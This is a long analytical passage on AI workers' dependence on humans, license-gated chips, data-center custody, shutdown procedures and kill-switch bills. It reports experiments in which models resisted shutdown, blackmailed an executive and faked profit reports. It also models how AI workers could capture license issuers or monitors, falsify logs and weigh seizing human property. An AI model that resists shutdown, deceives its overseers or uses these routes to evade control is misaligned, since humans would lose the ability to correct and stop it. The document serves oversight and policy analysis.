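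In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, disagree by decades about when AI will be self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it will more likely than not happen within ten years, and possibly within five. Lee puts the chance of it happening within twenty years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10 to 20 percent chance that it never happens.

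Part of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks their main weakness is their software, which could improve quickly and then spread to every robot already built. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind ours. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut, while a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week has to go back to the factory. He also expects companies to automate 95 to 99 percent of a task with simple machines and hire a person for the rest, because that is cheaper than using a humanoid robot.

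Lee and Cotra also disagree about how hard it would be for AI to learn what nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry disappeared but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity could take decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and expects future AI to learn quickly by trial and error. She also thinks very capable AI might skip humanoid robots and invent tiny machines that copy themselves. Lee thinks that would take much longer.

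Current robot production is far below what Cotra's forecast requires. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, most of which could do little useful work. Even if each could replace one person, they would fill only about one in 2,000 of 30 million jobs. The supply of precision gears limits production to about 500,000 robots a year. Building a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months in China (six to nine at the fastest) and two years or more in most Western countries.

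But if robots suddenly became useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. At 10 million a year, replacing 30 million people would take another three years. The estimate assumes that people run the factories, so production could grow faster if robots helped build more robots. I put more weight on Lee's doubts about repair than on the production figures, since robots that break every week would need a large repair industry.

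In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring dependence by how much an industry's output would fall if all its people left. Today it would fall by 100 percent in every major industry. She calls the point when the loss first drops below 100 percent "adequacy". Adequacy would be hard to notice, because no company would hand over its work to AIs that could barely do it. People might find out only by leaving a factory or power plant for a while and seeing what still ran.

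A cautious AI workforce would need to run the same test before relying on itself. AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed the people who run the grid and make chips would be gambling on skills it had never tried. Humans could watch for trials of those skills, such as a mine or chip plant that ran for months without staff. But companies have good commercial reasons to build unstaffed plants, so a trial could look like ordinary automation.

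AI workers' dependence on people also protects human lives better than human property. Cotra thinks AI could take over and stay in control while people still did essential physical work. AI workers who seized the data centers could pay technicians to stay, and the free-rider problem that usually keeps human workers from revolting would also discourage each technician from refusing to work for them.

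This would be easier for the AI workers if they needed fewer people. Lee thinks that at least a decade before full self-sufficiency, an AI could run a society by giving orders through earpieces to willing people wearing cameras. He still expects that to take far more than a thousand people, because the work is spread across mines, forests and telephone poles around the world. Cotra warns that once the number needed falls to thousands or hundreds, a small group of willing or coerced people could be enough.

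### Chips that need a license to run

Inspecting every small site is impractical, so some researchers propose chips that stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their licenses. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) compares these licenses to temporary passwords. Each license unlocks a set amount of computing, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its operator gets another.

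Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a design with thousands of small security circuits in each chip. Authorization takes four steps:

1. A security circuit generates a random number and sends it to the license issuer.
2. If the issuer approves, it signs a license for that number with a secret digital key.
3. The circuit checks the signature with a matching public key built into the chip, and adds to its allowance.
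4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the circuit blocks essential parts of the chip when none is left.

The random number stops anyone from reusing an old license, and the allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To get around the system, a thief would have to disable most of the circuits without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 of these circuits would take up only about 0.5 percent of an H100.

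Such a chip stops by default, so humans don't have to find it, reach it or send it a signal. This helps greatly against workers hidden in small sites. Gruetzemacher proposes similar hardware checks for robots, which would need regular authorization from human-controlled systems.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that updating the firmware, the built-in software that starts a chip, might add licensing to chips already in use. The chips would not need an internet connection, because someone could deliver licenses on a physical drive. But firmware is probably easier to defeat than special circuits, and chips that never received the update would keep running.

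*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that could always carry out a basic set of safe actions, even without a license. This would reduce the harm to hospitals and banks if the license issuer made a mistake, but it might also leave enough computing for a small group of AI workers to survive.

### What exists and what Congress has proposed

Parts of this technology already exist. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed chips with operating licenses. The think tank says today's versions would need strengthening against sophisticated attacks, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*. In December 2025, Nvidia announced a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across data centers and could show which country a chip is in.

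The main proposal in Congress is the Chip Security Act, which deals with where chips are located. In September 2026, CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* described location checks as a key proposal for stopping smuggling. The act would allow several ways to check location, including inspections, statements from companies and signals from the chips themselves, but none of these would stop a chip from running.

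As of mid-November 2026, the Chip Security Act was still pending, and legislators were considering it for the annual defense bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which gives the government up to a year to impose the main requirement. Because that requirement covers chips that companies export or move within foreign countries, the act would do little about AI workers in American data centers.

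Representative Bill Foster, who cosponsored the act, wants to go further. He earlier told Reuters that he planned a bill to stop chips from starting up without a proper license under export controls. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that he plans to introduce a bill in the new year that would require licenses to operate advanced AI chips. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking, but the chip industry's trade group calls the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible."

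### When AI runs the license office

When chips need licenses to run, control depends on who issues the licenses rather than who holds the data center. *Resourced Authority* (2026) places authority in such a system with whoever holds the key that signs the licenses. Petrie warns that anyone who steals this key can produce unlimited licenses, and the security circuits will accept them all.

AI workers who ran the license issuer's computers could approve their own requests through the normal system, without stealing anything. In one of Petrie's calculations, a million chips each have a thousand security circuits, and each circuit needs two licenses a day. That comes to two billion licenses a day, too many for humans to check one by one. The issuer would have to automate the work, and AI workers might write or operate the software.

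The workers could also prepare in advance by using a single day in control of the issuer to give the chips permission to run, which might last for years unless the chips capped their allowances. The workers could then let humans take back the issuer and still keep running, as long as the chips never lost power.

The workers could also use the same system against humans. If they controlled the issuer, they could refuse licenses to the enforcement AI's chips while renewing those for their own. They could also threaten to destroy every copy of the signing key, which would permanently disable all the chips that relied on it.

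Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to sign together, storing the keys in secure hardware, and using different keys for different batches of chips. As with the keys for retraining the enforcement AI, these measures help only if the signers can judge a request without relying on the AI workers' advice.

Officials would have far fewer and simpler decisions to make if they approved a fixed amount of computing for each site each day, using a list they had checked against the site's electricity meter. A small program with no AI in it could sign licenses up to that limit on a computer with no network connection. AI workers could still try to deceive the officials about what a site was doing.

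### Owning a site without having custody

Suppose a company owns a data center, its chips and its power plant. AI workers issue the door passes, run the cooling, assign jobs to machines, pay the suppliers and answer the owner's messages. The directors can vote to close the site, but they can carry out that decision only by instructing the AI workers.

Much of the equipment for this kind of control is already in place. The American Security Project notes that data centers depend on industrial control systems for cooling, fire suppression, door access and power distribution, and that these systems commonly have known weaknesses. No federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data center, and a background check would reveal little about an AI administrator.

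People can sometimes take over a computer-controlled system by hand. When Iranian hackers broke into the controllers of a Pennsylvania water authority in 2023, the authority had to switch to manual operation. That is possible only if the manual controls still work and somebody on site knows how to use them. A company that replaced its last technicians with AI workers would lose this option even if it kept the manual controls.

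An owner could test whether they really control a data center by disconnecting its AI for a day. Staff would open the doors with mechanical keys, run the cooling by hand, revoke an administrator's account and cut the power to a rack of their choice. They would check that the power was off with their own meter, because AI workers could falsify the display. Rehman criticizes the Chip Security Act for allowing "periodic" inspections, which give people time to move incriminating equipment. The owner's test should also be unannounced, and nobody should plan it on a calendar or email system that the AI workers run.

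Passing the test would be good evidence of physical control, but the test could miss hidden access. US officials reported in 2024 that Chinese hackers had kept access to American communications, energy, transportation and water networks for at least five years. AI workers with similar access could let a test succeed and lock the staff out later. The owner would also need people, or separately trained AI, to search the accounts and control software for hidden access.

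If the staff need the AI workers' help to open the doors, cool the machines or remove an administrator, the AI workers control the site even though the company owns it.

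## Carrying out a shutdown, and whether it would work

An owner who actually controls a data center can switch off its machines. But stopping an AI system can take several organizations, because one company may have built it, a second may have adapted it, and a third may own the building where it runs. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, arranges the possible responses in six escalating steps. Cutting the electricity comes last because it is the most disruptive and least precise.

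The times in this table are rough guesses, except for the hour at OpenAI, which comes from the company's own targets.

| Step | Who acts | How long it might take |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitoring | The developer, or the company using the model | Up to an hour from detection to a pause at OpenAI |
| 2. Revoking credentials | The developer and the cloud company | Minutes for each account they know about |
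| 3. Stopping the model | The developer | Minutes on its own servers |
| 4. Closing the facility | The data center's operator | Minutes to hours if willing, days or more through a court |
| 5. Cutting the network | Internet carriers, internet exchanges and the building's operator | Hours to days |
| 6. Cutting grid power | The utility, the grid operator or the government | Minutes to open the switch, perhaps weeks to get the authority |

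### From an alert to a pause

People can't stop an AI system until they notice something is wrong. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI overhauled its emergency procedure. Axios reports that an AI monitor reads the reasoning OpenAI's agents write as they work, and alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous. Staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

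The useful part of this rule is that staff who disagree, or who can't tell what an agent is doing, have to pause it by default. But according to TechSpot, OpenAI allows up to 30 minutes between detecting suspicious activity and sending the alert, so an agent could keep running for an hour after the first sign of trouble. In that time, an agent that produces 50 tokens per second could write about 135,000 words. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could transfer a 200-gigabyte set of model weights out of the building in under three minutes.

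OpenAI wants to remove the delay. The Next Web (2026) reports that the company told two members of Congress in September that it was building automated shutdown capabilities. It eventually aims to have a fully autonomous procedure for severe cases. An autonomous procedure would be faster, but it would also make the monitor a more valuable target, since anyone who controlled it could prevent or cause a shutdown.

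Monitors also miss attacks. Axios describes an Anthropic test in which a monitor faced 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. It missed 20 of the attacks in all ten tries and caught only 8 in all ten. This is a bigger problem with coordinated workers than with separate ones, because once one worker found an attack that the monitor always missed, all of them could use it.

### Revoking credentials and stopping the model

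An AI agent needs credentials, such as passwords and digital tokens, to use other computers. The developer or cloud company can revoke them, which stops the agent from acting but destroys nothing. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells Agent Kill Switch, which can block a single request, one agent or a whole company's account. Revoking credentials fails if the agent has others that no human knows about. Colgan and colleagues note that agents have already acquired and used such credentials during tests.

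Next, the developer can stop running the model. This works on its own servers but not on copies elsewhere.

Colgan and colleagues give an example in which the first three steps fail. A mid-sized company licenses a leading model, adapts it for commercial hacking work and runs it in a data center that rents space to many customers. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospitals. It creates new credentials as it goes, so nobody has a complete list. It collects payments disguised as consulting fees, and it sends its owner false activity logs, so monitoring shows nothing wrong. The model's developer can't stop it, because the license gives the developer no control over the adapted agent or the machines it runs on.

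### Closing the building or cutting its connections

The data center's operator could still switch off the machines. Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?* quotes Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, who says a local cutoff is "probably technically trivial" because someone can just unplug a cable. Vermeer thinks that local action could have been enough for the incidents seen so far, but that doing the same worldwide would be almost impossible.

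The operator might be hard to reach, might have lost control of its systems to the AI, or might refuse to shut the AI down. Vermeer points out that a company that shuts down a system loses business to its competitors, so it has reasons not to use a switch even when one is easy to build. A court could order a reluctant operator to act, but that takes time.

If the operator doesn't act, the authorities could try to cut the building off from the internet. They would have to reach the carriers that bring traffic to the site, the exchanges where networks meet, and whoever runs the building. The AI could get out through a single missed connection. If a site has ten connections and officials have a 95 percent chance of closing each one in time, the chance that they close all ten is about 60 percent. Colgan and colleagues add that the legal powers for this step are untested, badly suited to the purpose,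 or both.

Cutting the network also leaves the AI running. It can no longer send out copies of itself or direct workers elsewhere, but it may still control the doors and cooling of the building it runs in.

### Why backup generators defeat a grid cut

Operators design data centers to keep running through power cuts. When the grid fails, batteries immediately supply power until diesel generators start. The generators commonly have enough fuel for a day or more, and trucks can bring more. These backups work the same way whether a storm or a government cuts the power.

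Colgan and colleagues mention two recent events in which on-site power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection. *The grid just told data centers it might pull the plug*, by the design company ZURB, describes a power line failure near Washington. Data centers using 3.1 gigawatts switched to backup power within about 30 seconds, and lights flickered as far away as Chicago. Disconnecting many large sites at once might therefore disrupt other customers' electricity while the data centers kept working.

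Federal emergency orders already rely on these generators. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that the Energy Department has let two large grid operators make data centers switch to their own generators during heat waves, so that homes and other customers don't lose power. The computers would keep running during the switch. As of July, the operators had not needed to use this authority.

To make a grid cut work, somebody would also have to shut off the generators or block their fuel. An operator willing to shut off the generators can shut off the computers too, which makes the grid cut unnecessary. If the operator is unwilling, police have to enter the site. A grid cut alone mainly limits how long the site can run before its fuel runs out. That could still stop an AI that can't move, but one that can move would have plenty of time to leave.

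### Why US officials could not lawfully act quickly

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut a data center's power fast enough to stop an AI that had escaped control. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026) explains that grid rules have no procedure for suddenly disconnecting an industrial site because of what it is doing. Lawmakers did not expect activity inside one building to endanger people thousands of miles away within minutes.

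The best-known federal emergency power over electricity is Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act. *The President and the Power Grid* explains that the section lets the Energy Department order the temporary connection of power plants or transmission lines during a war or other emergency. Officials use it to keep electricity flowing. Someone who wanted to stop a data center would probably have to go to court, and the AI might copy itself elsewhere before a judge ruled.

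This finding applies mainly to what Colgan and colleagues call a middle-range case, a moderately dangerous system on machines that officials can identify. In an emergency that threatened the whole country, such as an open seizure of human property, officials might ignore the legal obstacles. The law would matter more in the weeks before such a seizure, when a shutdown would be easiest but the evidence might consist of some strange payments and a few stolen accounts.

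Government action can quickly take an AI model offline when the developer complies and controls the service. In June 2026, the Commerce Department put export controls on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that the controls barred only foreign nationals from using the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The department lifted the controls later that month.

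### Matching the switch to the incident

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), written for the Georgetown research center CSET, describes the same problem by level of technology. People can intervene in the chips and buildings, the networks, or the software through which an AI acts. Each level has an "intervention owner", the organization with the technical power to carry out an order, which may be a different company from the AI's developer.

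A shutdown can be narrow or broad at every level. An infrastructure owner can disconnect one chip or a whole data center, and a network owner can block one address or many. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, the developer may only need to block that customer. If an agent has escaped without its operator noticing, several owners may have to act together, and more bystanders will lose service.

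Feldgoise and colleagues say whoever issues a shutdown order has to know where the incident is coming from, how to stop it with the least disruption, who can do that and how to reach them. Someone also has to check afterwards that it worked. A government could answer some of this in advance by keeping a directory of the organizations that control each kind of intervention, with phone numbers and a named person on duty at each, but it is much harder to prepare for locating the AI.

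Refineries and chemical plants routinely use automatic emergency shutdown systems, which halt a process when a direct measurement such as pressure or temperature passes a preset limit. No gauge measures whether an AI has escaped control, so a person or another AI has to judge.

### The law in December 2026

Congress has not yet passed a law requiring AI developers to be able to shut down their systems. The main proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on July 23. It would cover an AI system only if developing it took more than $100 million of computing at US cloud prices, and the company offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year.

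The Department of Homeland Security would require these companies to keep the ability to stop their models from running, cut off users and shut the system down. They would have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The bill counts several things as incidents:

- An AI sabotages a lawful instruction to shut down.
- It hides its abilities or actions from a monitor.
- It causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage that its developer or operator did not intend.
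- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

If the department decided that an incident had occurred, it could order the company to respond, up to a full shutdown, after consulting the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence. The company could ask the department to reconsider within 48 hours, which would not suspend the order, and could challenge the order in a federal appeals court. The fine would be up to $2 million a day for breaking the general rules and up to $20 million a day for defying an order. A company that earned $50 billion a year from its AI would take in about $137 million a day, nearly seven times the higher fine, so the fine alone might not be enough to make it comply.

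The bill would not have covered the incident that built support for it. It excludes anything that happens during structured testing, and it covers only systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The law could also fail to cover a developer's internal AI workers, because the company doesn't offer them to others, even though those workers might have the best access to its weights and monitoring.

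The bill is also limited to what developers and operators can do to their own systems, and gives nobody a new power over electricity or internet connections. Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals in general for specifying who may decide to stop an AI but not how anyone would do it.

In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends. If that fails, he can reintroduce it in January, when he becomes chair of the House Democratic caucus.

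Another bill, the FRONTIER Act from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, deals with oversight of leading AI developers. As introduced, it would stop states from adding their own rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. According to a summary Trahan published in November, a revised version would preserve stricter state laws, but the new text has not appeared. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give AI companies a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws.

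*Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) covers three more Senate proposals. Kennedy, a Republican, wanted to require developers to build in a shutdown mechanism. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban artificial superintelligence, and Josh Hawley had a bipartisan bill on security, civil liberties and labor. In September, senators from both parties expected none of the three to advance.

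California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed an executive order on September 18 to speed up independent oversight of AI and advance the creation of a kill switch. Feldgoise and colleagues list it among recent proposals for such switches. A governor's order directs state agencies, and putting new duties on private companies would normally take legislation. The Next Web reports that since August 2 the European Commission has been able to order a general-purpose AI model withdrawn or recalled from the EU market. A recall would stop companies from offering the model there, but it would not by itself stop copies that AI workers were secretly running.

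The British government has refused to create a shutdown power. *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, by the campaign group ControlAI, describes a proposal by the MP Alex Sobel that would let a minister order UK data centers to shut down in an AI emergency. Members of the House of Lords also asked for emergency powers (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*). In September the Cabinet Office answered that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*). The government's reason was that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or build it elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*).

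That is a good argument against relying on a national switch to stop a model everywhere, but a weaker one against Sobel's proposal, because shutting down a British data center would still take its machines away from whatever was running on them. In December, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave a different reason for not passing a British AI law. He was concerned that it could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could’*). A country that depends on foreign AI may find it hard to threaten to switch that AI off.

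### Why an uncertain AI might accept an off switch

The early steps of a shutdown would be much easier if the AI cooperated. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out when an AI would have a reason to cooperate.

Suppose an AI wants whatever its human overseer wants, but isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action worth U to the human, who knows U. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or let the human decide whether to switch it off. A rational human will allow the action if U is positive and stop the AI if U is negative.

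Acting at once is worth the average value of U, and switching off is worth zero. Letting the human decide is worth more than either if U could be positive or negative, because the human keeps the good outcomes and turns the bad ones into zeros. The AI's gain from letting the human decide is

E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the average over everything the AI thinks possible. This is never negative.

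For example, suppose the action is worth 10 if the AI has understood the human correctly and −10 if it hasn't.

| AI's confidence that it is right | Value of acting at once | Value of letting the human decide | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The AI gains less from keeping the switch as it grows more confident, and it gains nothing once it is certain. An AI that was certain but mistaken would have no reason to keep the switch, even though humans would need it most in that case.

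The human can also be wrong. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, and the AI is right with probability p (at least one half), the gain from deferring in this example becomes 10(1 − p − e), so the AI should defer only if the human is less likely than the AI to be wrong. An AI that is 90 percent sure would defer to someone who is wrong 5 percent of the time, but not to someone who is wrong 15 percent of the time. Experienced AI workers might conclude that they know better than their overseers, and they might be right about most decisions.

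Developers could try to keep AI workers uncertain. Shulman's practice of returning workers to a saved state would erase some of the confidence they had gained on the job. But uncertainty gives an AI a reason to allow shutdown only if it wants to serve its overseer. Workers who want human property for themselves learn nothing useful from a human's decision to stop them, so they gain nothing by allowing it.

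### Experiments on shutdown resistance

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research tested whether language models would let someone shut them down mid-task. The models had to answer a series of questions, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, a model learned that requesting the next question would shut it down. The researchers counted it as resisting if it still answered later questions.

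Researchers first found resistance to shutdown in OpenAI's reasoning models, then tested 13 models in more than 100,000 trials. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97 percent of runs, even when explicitly instructed to allow it. Rates varied widely between developers, and *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that xAI's Grok 4 resisted most.

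In July 2025, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda offered a different explanation for the models' resistance to shutdown in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* The models had been told to finish the task and to allow the shutdown, but not which instruction was more important. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda's prompt said clearly that allowing the shutdown took priority, the resistance disappeared. The models seemed to be trying too hard to finish their work, rather than trying to survive.

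*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) is also skeptical. It argues that most of the results for 12 of the 13 models could count as evidence against widespread resistance. It separates the modest claim that some current models resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future models will resist when doing so would lead to catastrophe. The experiments support the first claim but are weak evidence for the second.

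Ambiguity probably explains much of the effect, but the result can still do harm. Somebody who orders a shutdown in an emergency may not have time to write a perfect instruction, and the workers may have thousands of earlier instructions that describe their tasks as urgent. An agent that blocks a shutdown to finish a spreadsheet is as much of a problem for the person trying to stop it as one that blocks it to preserve itself. The cause matters more for the remedy, because developers can fix an unclear instruction far more easily than a hidden aim.

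Later experiments went beyond text. Palisade Research tested whether an AI-controlled robot would resist being shut down. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* reports that instructions allowing a shutdown made resistance less common but did not eliminate it.

Some tests put models under more pressure. In Anthropic's best-known experiment, leading models learned that a fictional company planned to replace them, and they blackmailed the executive responsible in 79 to 96 percent of runs. *The Law of Stop* also describes a 2026 study in which financial agents facing dismissal faked profit reports and denied it when confronted. It warns that such experiments show a behavior is possible without showing that it is common. The researchers built these situations to provoke bad behavior, and an ordinary shutdown might not provoke any.

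*ShutdownMod* (October 2026) tries to make shutdown tests more realistic. It inserts a shutdown request into a recording of an agent at work, so researchers can turn almost any task into a test. The agent can check a digital signature to see whether the request came from an authorized operator. This removes one good reason to refuse, since an agent that obeyed every stop request would be easy to sabotage. The study also examines the reasons agents give for refusing, such as putting the task first, and how easily they can recognize the test.

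Even a direct choice to keep running is weak evidence of a model's motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) has a very small model choose between two words, "keep" and "stop", in invented shutdown scenarios. It cautions that choosing "keep" doesn't show that the model has a goal of preserving itself. The study tries to shift such choices toward "stop" without changing the model's answers to unrelated questions.

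A low rate of resistance could still matter in a large workforce. If 1 percent of ten million copies ignored a shutdown order, 100,000 would keep running. At the number of copies per chip in the earlier example, they would need only about 4,000 chips. But an average from tests of single agents may be a poor guide to how a fully coordinated workforce would behave. Its copies could obey every order in testing and then all refuse a real shutdown order.

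### When the target is the whole workforce

Officials can use other AI systems to help stop one, but if they want to stop the whole AI workforce, the systems they would rely on are among those they need to shut down. AI workers may run the monitors, administer the accounts, operate the data centers and manage the power grid. They may also summarize the evidence for the official who decides, draft the court application and deliver the order.

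Colgan and colleagues list four ways the early steps could all fail: the developer might be unwilling to act, the developer might be unable to act, the AI might have taken over the developer's systems, or people might not agree in time that they had lost control. A capable AI could try to cause all four by deceiving, persuading or threatening the people involved. The six steps add little protection if the same workers operate all of them.

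The number of alarms would also grow with the workforce. Suppose a monitor raises one false alarm a day for every thousand workers. Ten million workers would set off 10,000 false alarms a day, and if each takes half an hour to check, more than 200 people would have to be on duty at any moment. OpenAI's rule would pause every worker whose alarm the checkers didn't reach in time. Managers would be tempted to loosen the rule or to let AI workers check the alarms. A coordinated workforce could encourage this by setting off harmless alarms for months.

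Many people would also oppose a shutdown order because they depended on the workers. Lieu's bill would require the government to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, and suggests moving essential operations to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. An earlier version would help if a recent update had caused the fault, but if the workers' shared aims were older than the update, the replacement might be part of the same plan. Separately trained AI or simple software would be safer for hospitals and water systems, but somebody would have to install and test it long before the emergency.

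The order could also provoke the seizure it was meant to prevent. In the earlier example, well-paid workers expected 60 units from peace and needed a 43 percent chance of success before a seizure was worthwhile. If they came to believe there was an 80 percent chance that humans would soon shut them down permanently, peace would be worth only 12 units to them, and a 13 percent chance of success would be enough. Lieu's bill would require companies to notify users affected by a shutdown order where practicable. That is sensible when the users are hospitals, but the notice would also warn any AI workers among them.

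Promising to restart the workers once it was safe would reduce this danger, because workers who believed the promise would lose much less by complying. Lieu's bill would already make companies preserve a model's weights after a shutdown order, mainly so that investigators can examine the model. But the promise would also mean that workers lose less if a revolt fails, so humans might want to offer it only to workers who stop when told.

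As with chip licenses, AI workers who took control of the shutdown system could use it against the enforcement AI. The enforcement AI would therefore need a separate shutdown system, with different keys and different people in charge.

Humans could prepare for a shutdown by pausing a randomly chosen tenth of the AI workforce for a day each week, with people sending the order by a route that AI workers don't manage. This would show which services had no fallback. A company that couldn't manage during these pauses would have little chance of managing in a full shutdown. Workers who were used to being paused would also have less reason to treat the next pause as an attack.

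## Counting the cost of a conflict for each side

Shutting down the whole workforce would hurt the people who ordered it, because hospitals, banks and food suppliers would lose workers they depend on. A fight over the data centers could do more lasting damage to both sides. Even AI workers who expected to win might be deterred from seizing human property if the damage would leave them too little to make victory worthwhile.

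The damage expected from a conflict deters only the side that would suffer it. If a conflict would ruin humans but barely affect the AI workers, the prospect of it would not restrain the workers, and it may make humans afraid to fight back.

### What each side could lose

Human losses count toward D, the damage term in the break-even rule, only if the workers care about them. Even if the workers don't, those losses affect whether humans would dare to retaliate.

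| Loss | Who bears it | Effect on the workers' decision |
|---|---|---|
| Destroyed chips and power plants | Both sides | Raises D, because the workers run on them |
| Deleted copies | The workers | Raises D a little if they accept deletion, and a lot if they value their own survival |
| Lost trade | Both sides | Raises D if the workers still need human labor or goods |
| Interrupted services, such as water and medical care | Humans | Makes retaliation less likely |
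| Wrecked roads, pipes and networks | Mostly humans | Makes retaliation less likely, and raises D if the workers need them |
| Human deaths | Humans | Makes retaliation less likely if it would cause the deaths |

In the earlier example, the workers could take 100 units of property and would do 20 units of damage. Suppose that chips and power plants make up two-thirds of the property, and that humans threaten to destroy 90 percent of them if the workers attempt a seizure. Carrying out the threat would cost successful workers another 60 units. If humans do so with probability c, the break-even chance is

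W / (W + 100 − 20 − 60c)

| Chance that humans retaliate | Break-even chance when W is 5 | Break-even chance when W is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 43% |
| 50% | 9% | 55% |
| 100% | 20% | 75% |

The threat of retaliation works much better against well-paid workers. Workers on a subsistence wage would still attack if they had a 30 percent chance of success, even if they were certain that humans would retaliate. The table does not account for the possibility that retaliation could also reduce their chance of winning.

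### Shulman's war between copies

The main reason to doubt that the prospect of heavy losses in a war would deter AI workers is that they may not mind dying. In his 2010 paper, Shulman imagines a contest between two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care about their own survival. Either power could completely destroy the other with a first strike, but retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants.

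Attacking would be a disaster for the individuals, because each would face a 90 percent chance of death. The superorganisms would lose the same share of their members but could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and run new copies on it. Shulman argues that this would be no worse for them than the deletion and replacement they go through every day.

Suppose that peace is worth 1 unit to each inhabitant and that victory would eventually double what the winners have. A selfish individual who attacks has a one-in-ten chance of surviving to enjoy 2 units, so attacking is worth only 0.2 units to them. Members of a superorganism care about what the group will have after it recovers, so attacking is worth 2 units to them.

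Deletion is also a weak threat against selfish workers who, like the Alices, expect their owners to evict them anyway. It strongly deters only workers who want to survive and expect to if they keep the peace.

### Why lost hardware matters more than lost copies

Shulman's example depends on replacing the hardware quickly. Saved copies need machines to run on, so if retaliation destroyed 90 percent of the chips, only about a tenth of the workforce could run at once, however many backups survived.

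If the surviving hardware then doubled at a steady rate, it would reach the old level after 3.3 doublings. Over that time, the workers would lose as much output as the full workforce produces in about two doubling times.

| Time for hardware to double | Time to recover | Output lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 10 weeks | 6 weeks of full output |
| 1 year | 3.3 years | 2 years of full output |
| 2 years | 6.6 years | 4 years of full output |

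Shulman assumed that an economy of emulations might double in weeks, so it would soon recover from the loss. But today even a robot factory takes about a year to build in China, and a plant for advanced chips is far more complicated.

The AI workers might not be able to rebuild at all. If they still needed people to mine materials and make chips, and the war had killed or scattered those people, their surviving hardware would slowly wear out.

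In Shulman's war, the attackers destroy their enemy, and the retaliation falls on their own territory. AI workers seizing human property, however, would be fighting humans over the same data centers, so retaliation would destroy much of what the workers wanted to take. Humans would also still be there to fight the surviving tenth.

A patient workforce might accept even a slow recovery. If the workers expected to hold the property for a thousand years, four lost years of output would be less than half a percent of the total. Slow rebuilding therefore deters workers who want results soon, but deterring very patient ones may require damage they could never repair.

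It's also uncertain whether humans could do so much damage. Assadi told AXRP that weaker groups, such as insurgents, often make a conflict damaging for stronger ones even when they lose. He also pointed out that a computer is much easier to ruin than a piece of land. AIs about to lose their data center could blow it up and leave nothing to steal, and human owners could threaten to do the same.

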